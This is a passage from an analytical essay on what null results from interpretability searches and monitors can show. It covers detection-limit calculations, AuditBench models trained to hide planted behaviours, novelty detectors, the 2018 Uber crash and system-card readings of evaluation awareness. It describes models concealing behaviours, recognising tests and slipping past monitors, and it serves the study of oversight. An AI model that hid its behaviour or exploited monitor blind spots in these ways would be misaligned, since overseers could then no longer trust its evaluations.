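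Ferrara's study is a good template for a null result, though its subject is self-report. Ferrara asked eight open models whether their own computation had been altered, and included sham runs with no alteration. Across 11,216 pairs, the answers separated real alterations from shams with an AUC of about 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. Two controls strengthen this null result. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs correctly, so the test could detect the ability. Linear probes also showed that the information to be reported was present in the activations.

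Even this null result covers only the model's answers. The chat model Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but the confidence it attached to that answer separated real alterations from sham ones with an AUC of 0.647.

Controls for deception are much harder to obtain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. Without such examples, nobody can state the detection limit of a deception probe.

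### Two calculations

Suppose an examiner already has a feature that fires whenever a model represents the concept, and runs 3,000 independent inputs from $D$ without seeing it fire. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

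A bound of 0.1% is useful, but a service that handles a billion inputs a day could still have a million cases a day. To bound the rate at one in a million, the examiner would need three million inputs. If the feature fires on only 60% of real cases, the original bound rises to about 0.17%. If users ask about things that never came up in $D$, there is no bound.

Independence matters just as much, because many answers to the same question are much weaker evidence than the same number of answers to different questions. In the experiment that did prevent broad misalignment, Nadaf kept the harmful directions out of the activations during training. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers across 83 groups of related prompts. Treating each group as one observation, as Nadaf does for statistical tests, puts an upper bound of about 3.6% on the rate of misaligned answers. Counting each answer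 separately would lower that bound to 0.14%, assuming 2,100 answers, as in the comparison model.

The other calculation starts from a prior. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain concept, and uses a search that finds 60% of the concepts that are present and never raises a false alarm. After a null result, the probability that the concept is present is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7} = \frac{0.12}{0.82} \approx 15\%.$$

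The search has halved the examiner's suspicion. To bring it below 1%, the search would have to find nearly 98% of the concepts present.

Few studies have measured rates of this kind. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then used various tools to try to identify each behaviour.

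| Search | Share found | Probability after a null, from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Best result of the three weak SAE designs, on artificial features | 9% | 28% |
| Investigator with ordinary chat | 35.5% | 22% |
| Investigator with its best tool | 58.0% | 15% |
| Best tool, on the group of models where it did best | 86.6% | 5% |

The last column wrongly assumes that the searches produced no false alarms. The investigator always made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, so it never returned a null result. The last two rows also show that the success rate depends on how the model acquired the behaviour. The tool did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on models trained with demonstrations of the behaviour and a stronger method for preventing confessions. A hidden behaviour that arose by itself might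 resemble either group, or neither.

A second search helps if it finds concepts the first one missed. If it catches 60% of them, the 15% falls to about 6%, but repeating a search that misses the same concepts leaves the figure at 15%. *What Lies Beyond Perception* states the general condition that an extra monitor adds to what a group can distinguish only if it separates two inputs that none of the others separates. In *AuditBench*, giving the investigator summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, slightly lowered its overall success, to 30.9%. With the summaries, it identified models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but its successes at identifying a hidden concern with animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. An overseer would do well to run the investigator both with and without the summaries, though comparing only the overall scores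 would suggest dropping Petri.

### What existing certificates cover

Several recent interpretability methods come with mathematical guarantees about the quality or stability of what a search found, but not about whether the search was complete.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, study methods that label a neuron with the concept that best matches its activity. They resample the test images, repeat the labelling, and collect the most frequent labels into a set. The set contains the right concept with a guaranteed probability, provided the concept was on the list of candidates and matched the neuron better than the other candidates by some margin. The guarantee does not cover a concept missing from the list, as "Camden" might be.

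Their analysis also shows why rare concepts are difficult. When a method measures the match between a neuron and one concept by AUC, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)N}}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$, where $N$ is the number of images and $\rho$ the share that contain the concept. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.03 if half of them contain it. If one in a thousand does, the bound is 0.43, which is nearly the whole distance between guessing and perfection.

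In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee for *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular job. They delete each example in a concept's dataset with probability 0.6, use the remaining examples to search for the circuit, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a neuron as "in" if it appears in the circuit consistently enough, certify it as "out" if it is consistently missing, and leave the rest uncertified. In their experiments, the guarantee covered a change to at most one image in the dataset.

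"Certified out" means that the search algorithm reliably leaves the neuron out. It does not certify absence, because an algorithm that always looks for the wrong thing is also reliable. Anani and colleagues themselves warn that people could misread certified explanations as complete accounts of a model.

Other certificates go further within a fixed list of possibilities. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) starts with 64 candidate descriptions of how an image network works, then edits images to rule out candidates until those left agree about every other edit within a set range. In all 53,496 runs where one of the candidates was correct, the certificate predicted the network's answers. In one group of networks, no candidate was correct for 8% of the images, and the result doesn't extend to those.

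*ApproxBrain* (2026) certifies that a small set of neurons is enough to reproduce the response of a network modelled on a nervous system. The set isn't necessarily unique, and the paper found others that worked under a looser tolerance. In one network, the input and output neurons alone reproduced most of the response, so almost any circuit would have passed. *ApproxBrain* therefore recommends reporting that baseline, the tolerance and the search budget with every such claim. A certificate that a representation is absent needs to report all three as well.

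### Whether a bounded claim is enough

Researchers disagree about how much a safety argument can rest on claims like these. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will become highly reliable for systems far more capable than people, but still thinks overseers should combine imperfect methods.

The best argument for accepting bounded claims is that insisting on proof would leave an overseer with almost no evidence about abstract concepts such as deception, because exact collisions are rare and cover little. A bounded claim can be checked, improved and combined with others, as in the calculation where a second search lowered the figure from 15% to 6%. Nanda argues that even a method that misses many things adds value if its errors differ from those of other methods. This argument seems especially persuasive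 for systems that are dangerous but not superhuman, where making deception harder and riskier may be enough.

The first argument against is that a deceptive model isn't a random sample. The 0.1% bound holds for inputs drawn from $D$, but a model could behave differently on exactly the inputs that $D$ lacks. Training could also push a model towards internal computations that a particular tool can't read, which would invalidate any detection limit measured on planted concepts. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that a safety case based only on behaviour must assume the model's cooperation to conclude that the model lacks an ability. That assumption is hard to justify when the question is whether the model is hiding something. Nanda asks how much of a model an examiner would have to understand before ruling out deception, and whether 99% would be enough.

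One reply to Nanda's essay proposes a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it, so they wouldn't have to search for it. Another commenter objected that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it covers. The understood part might also carry hidden information in the exact values of its activations. For now, the proposal describes a goal without a method an overseer could use to reach it.

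Both sides could accept a limited claim that supports an equally limited conclusion, such as "this model rarely represents $C$ on traffic like last month's". False confidence comes from inferring from such a claim that "this model can't deceive us". The risk of that inference depends on the concept. For lamp colour or a social bias, examiners can plant realistic controls, and training usually doesn't reward hiding the concept, so a good null result deserves considerable weight. For deception in a capable model, the controls are doubtful, and the best tool in *AuditBench* found 58% of what researchers had planted, whereas an overseer who starts with a 30% suspicion needs a tool that finds nearly 98%. On present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger argument about deception.

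## What the distinction changes for monitoring

A monitor watches an AI system and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. If it raises no alarm, it may have no representation of the thing it should have flagged, which is a fault in the monitor. But developers offer the lack of an alarm as reassurance when they report that they looked inside a model and saw no sign of, say, an intention to deceive.

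### Detectors that respond to what is missing

An image classifier can answer only with the classes it has learned, so engineers often add a *novelty detector* to warn of anything else. The simplest one reuses the classifier. Let $z$ be the network's activations just before its output, and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. The classifier's score for that class is $w_k \cdot z$, and the detector calls an image novel when even the highest score,

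$$\max_k \; w_k \cdot z,$$

is low.

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the *familiarity hypothesis* to explain why this works. They argued that the detector responds mainly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. A hoverboard gets low scores because it lacks the features of a car, a bicycle or anything else in the training data. But if the hoverboard is next to a parked car, the car activates the car features and keeps the highest score high, so the detector gives no warning. The detector can also make the opposite error and flag a familiar car as novel when something hides part of it.

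Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Images from the six known classes strongly activated about ten features each, compared with about six for images from the other four. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to see which features depended on it. Across 857 images of new classes, nearly all the variation in the novelty score came from features that normally count in favour of a known class. In the image that the detector rated most novel, weak activation of these features lowered the highest score by 6.2. Features that respond to an object's absence lowered it by another 1.1, and all other features lowered it by less than 0.2.

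Blurring the familiar objects also made them harder to tell from new ones, lowering the detector's AUC from 0.67 to 0.54, as the hypothesis predicts for hidden objects. The experiment left out photographs with more than one object, so the case of the hoverboard beside the car remained a prediction. It follows fairly directly from how the score works, but how strongly it holds would depend on how a network combines features from different parts of a picture.

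A new object can go undetected even when no familiar object is beside it. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar one it was trained on.

### A fault in the encoder or in the score

When a detector misses new objects, the encoder may have failed to represent what is new about them, or the detector's score may ignore features that do represent it. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) separates these faults with an "oracle", a classifier trained on the encoder's output using labelled examples of the new classes. A real monitor has no such examples, so the oracle is useful only for measuring what the features contain.

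On CIFAR-10, again with six known classes, the usual detector had an AUC of 0.776. The oracle reached 0.905 from the same features, so they contained information that the detector did not use. With an encoder trained on all ten classes, an oracle reached 0.987, though this figure is probably optimistic because Garrepalli describes training this encoder on the test data too. On CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 new classes, the three corresponding AUCs were 0.717, 0.789 and 0.809. There, better scoring raised the AUC more than a better encoder did, but many errors remained even with both.

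*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to fix the problem of ignored features. It points out that a classifier gives each class near-zero weights on many features, because those features matter only for other classes. Suppose a class has weights (1, 1, 0) and its images typically produce the features (4, 4, 0), for a score of 8. An unknown object that produces (4, 4, 6) also scores 8, because the third feature has zero weight for that class.

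COSTARR joins the raw features to the weighted ones and compares the result with the average for the class. The typical image gives (4, 4, 0, 4, 4, 0) and the unknown one (4, 4, 6, 4, 4, 0). The cosine similarity between them is

$$\frac{64}{8 \times 10} = 0.8,$$

so the two no longer look identical. COSTARR rescales this similarity to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a normalised version of the class score. In one ImageNet class, the average class score was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently put in that class. The average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369. Rabinowitz and colleagues report significant improvements on several measures across five network designs. In terms of the four cases, they repaired an unused representation.

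COSTARR can't help with something the encoder ignores. For that, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, go back to the input. They use a type of network whose whole computation on an input $x$ reduces to a single set of weights, $\theta(x)$. Training pushes these weights to line up with the parts of the input that the network responds to. Their novelty score is

$$1 - \cos\angle\big(\theta(x),\, x\big).$$

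An object that the encoder ignores appears in $x$ but not in $\theta(x)$, which widens the angle and raises the score. The method adds this score to an ordinary familiarity score.

Across eight benchmarks, the combined method averaged an AUC of 95.3%, compared with 93.8% for the best earlier method. On photographs of manufactured goods with small defects, it scored 89.3%, while a method suited to such defects scored 99.1%. Sivaprasad and Fritz also report cutting errors by up to 40%, but they describe these errors as missed anomalies in the abstract and as false positives where they present the result. It is therefore unclear whether a monitor using the method would miss fewer anomalies or raise fewer false alarms.

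### When a second monitor helps

A probe on a model's activations is a detector that uses the model as its encoder, so it can't recover information the activations lack. Language models rarely give different inputs exactly the same activations. But when a model hasn't formed a concept, the probe has to learn from its own labelled examples how to construct that concept from other features in the activations, and a small probe may be unable to do so.

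Probes are better suited to detecting a model's plans than to detecting hazards the model has overlooked. A plan that guides the model's output must affect its activations, so there is at least something for a probe to detect. An overlooked hazard may leave no usable information in the activations. In that case, an overseer needs a monitor with a different encoder or a different input.

Weather stations are a simple example of a different input. A rain gauge blocked by dust or debris reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, compared methods that detect blocked gauges by checking each one against nearby stations. These methods worked well when faults were scattered at random, but less well when a large group of neighbouring gauges failed together, as they might in a dust storm. Two new methods that analyse all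 the stations jointly were better at detecting these clustered faults.

Monitors for AI systems can fail together too. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous cases independently, both will miss only 1%. But if half of the first monitor's misses have a cause that also makes the second miss them, both will miss at least 5%. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily share gaps, even if different companies built them. Adding a different encoder can help without a new sensor, as when researchers added DINOv2's features to a vision-language model that used CLIP. It can't help if the input the encoders share has already lost the relevant detail.

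### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records in detail what the software computed.

The car, a Volvo controlled by Uber's driving system, was travelling at 44 mph. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away, more than twice the distance the car needed to stop within Uber's limits on braking.

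| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

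The system never labelled her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk when the design had no provision for jaywalking pedestrians. This part of the failure is closest to an unformed concept. The software gave most kinds of object a typical goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle, but gave none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a person's speed to predict that they would cross, if it kept detecting and labelling them as a pedestrian.

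The labels were misrepresentations. The system had a category for pedestrians, and its predictions depended on the category it chose, but it chose the wrong one. ("Bicycle" was partly right, since she was pushing one.)

Whenever the label changed, the software that predicted paths also stopped considering where the object had been. Without those earlier positions, a bicycle crossing the road could look the same as one standing in it. An earlier stage had recorded the positions, but they were lost at the prediction stage, so training the predictor more on the same inputs could not have recovered the object's movement.

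In the final part, the system had a correct representation but did not use it. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it placed her in the car's path and recognised an emergency, but its design suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.

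The delay probably mattered. About 22 metres remained when the system recognised the emergency, and the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The police estimated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, about 9.0 m/s². Its stopping distance at that rate was

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9.0} \approx 21 \text{ metres}.$$

Full braking might therefore have stopped the car just in time if the brakes had engaged instantly. Brakes take a moment to engage, but even if the car hadn't stopped in time, braking would have made the impact much slower than the actual 39 mph.

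The car had two other possible monitors. One was the human operator, who looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

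The other was Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo was testing its own product. Both companies thought the two systems' radars would probably interfere because they used the same frequencies.

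Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own system was driving. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made this estimate itself, after studying the crash closely.

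### What internal readings in system cards can support

The distinction also matters when a monitor detects nothing. A *system card* is a developer's report of the tests it ran on a new model. Good behaviour in those tests may mean little if the model recognised that it was being tested, so developers have started to look for this recognition inside the model as well as in what it writes.

Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, an automated process sampled transcripts and flagged those where sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness were at or above the 99th percentile. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered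 them for worrying behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, adds that the autoencoder took its input from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

This method is good for finding transcripts that people should read. In one flagged episode, a feature for strategic manipulation was active. But the threshold is a percentile, so if Anthropic calculated it from the same transcripts, about one in a hundred would pass it for each feature whether or not the model was deceiving anyone. Whether the filter finds any worrying transcripts also depends on how often the features fail to fire during real deception.

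A search that starts from features representing deception cannot show that the model lacks a concept of deception. At most, it can support the claim that these features were rarely active when the model was acting badly or being tested. That claim needs the same details as a certificate of absence, including the tool's detection limit.

A model's written comments and internal readings can give different impressions of its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, another of the summaries, reports that Mythos Preview wrote about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. The software company remio reports that internal readings showed awareness of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, including some where the model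 wrote nothing about it.

Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic also suppressed these internal representations and studied whether the model's behaviour changed. If behaviour stays the same, the model may still be using a second representation of being tested that the researchers didn't suppress, like the network that stored a value twice.

Outside researchers can run similar checks on open models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish tests from real use, and the probes generalised across prompts. The results also suggest that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception tests as tests. A low rate of deception on those prompts is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves elsewhere.

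Evaluation awareness also provides a natural positive control, which deception mostly lacks. When a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, examiners can check whether their internal detector also fires. If it fires in 80 of 100 such transcripts, it misses a fifth of them. It may miss more of the cases where the model is aware of the test but doesn't write about it, because the internal signal could be weaker there.

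Other system cards show why a lack of findings supports only cautious conclusions. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more written evaluation awareness than in earlier models, alongside improvements on most alignment measures. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties, and compared it with Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as a very low alignment risk. How reassuring this is depends on the assessment of Fable 5. In its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had come to light.

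OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses *verbalized metagaming*, where a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded in its chain of thought (the text it writes while working towards an answer). A monitor of this text can detect only what the model writes down. Transformer reports that Astra expressed much more evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it wrote down less of its reasoning, so the true rate of evaluation awareness may be even higher.

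In an update to the card, OpenAI says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and asks readers to consider it together with the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. Transformer quotes Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, as saying that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". This seems right for tests that a model can recognise. Internal readings could restore some of the tests' value, but only if examiners know how often those readings fail to detect that the model has recognised a test.

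### Choosing a repair

Recovering lost information requires a change before the point where it is lost, such as a new sensor, a different tokenizer, or a path predictor that keeps an object's history. If the network has not formed a concept, it needs training data for which the concept is useful. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100 with a detector for ten known classes. When they trained the network on 80 additional classes, its AUC for detecting ten new classes rose from 0.757 to 0.886, although none of the new classes was among the 80.

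If a system represents something but doesn't use it, engineers should retrain or rewrite the link between the representation and the output, as Uber did when it changed its braking rules. A system that represents something wrongly needs better labels and calibration, which adjusts its confidence to match how often it is right.

When a monitor misses a case, the easiest response is usually to adjust its threshold to make it more sensitive. This works only if the missed cases score differently from ordinary ones. If a hoverboard beside a car gets the same score as the car alone, any threshold that flags the hoverboard scene will also flag the car alone.

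One objection is that a monitor only needs to catch failures, not explain them. Volvo's braking system had no information about why Uber's software kept changing its labels, yet it prevented most of the simulated collisions. The objection is correct in an emergency, when the car should brake first and engineers can work out the cause later.

The cause matters more when people design the monitor or decide what to do after an alarm. Uber delayed braking because it feared false alarms, and a monitor that can't represent the difference between a hazard and noise will produce many of them. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more hazards. To reduce both errors, engineers need to know whether to improve the encoder or the score, which Garrepalli's oracle measures. Tematelewo built a similar step into a system for wildlife photographs. After detecting something new, the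 system identifies the type of novelty and responds accordingly. Repairs matched to the diagnosed cause also greatly improved answers to questions about images, even though the diagnoses were uncertain.

The objection is weakest when a developer cites a lack of alerts from a monitor as evidence of safety, because a monitor that can't represent the danger won't raise an alert either. Examiners can plant failures to help them tell whether the monitor would have caught a real one.
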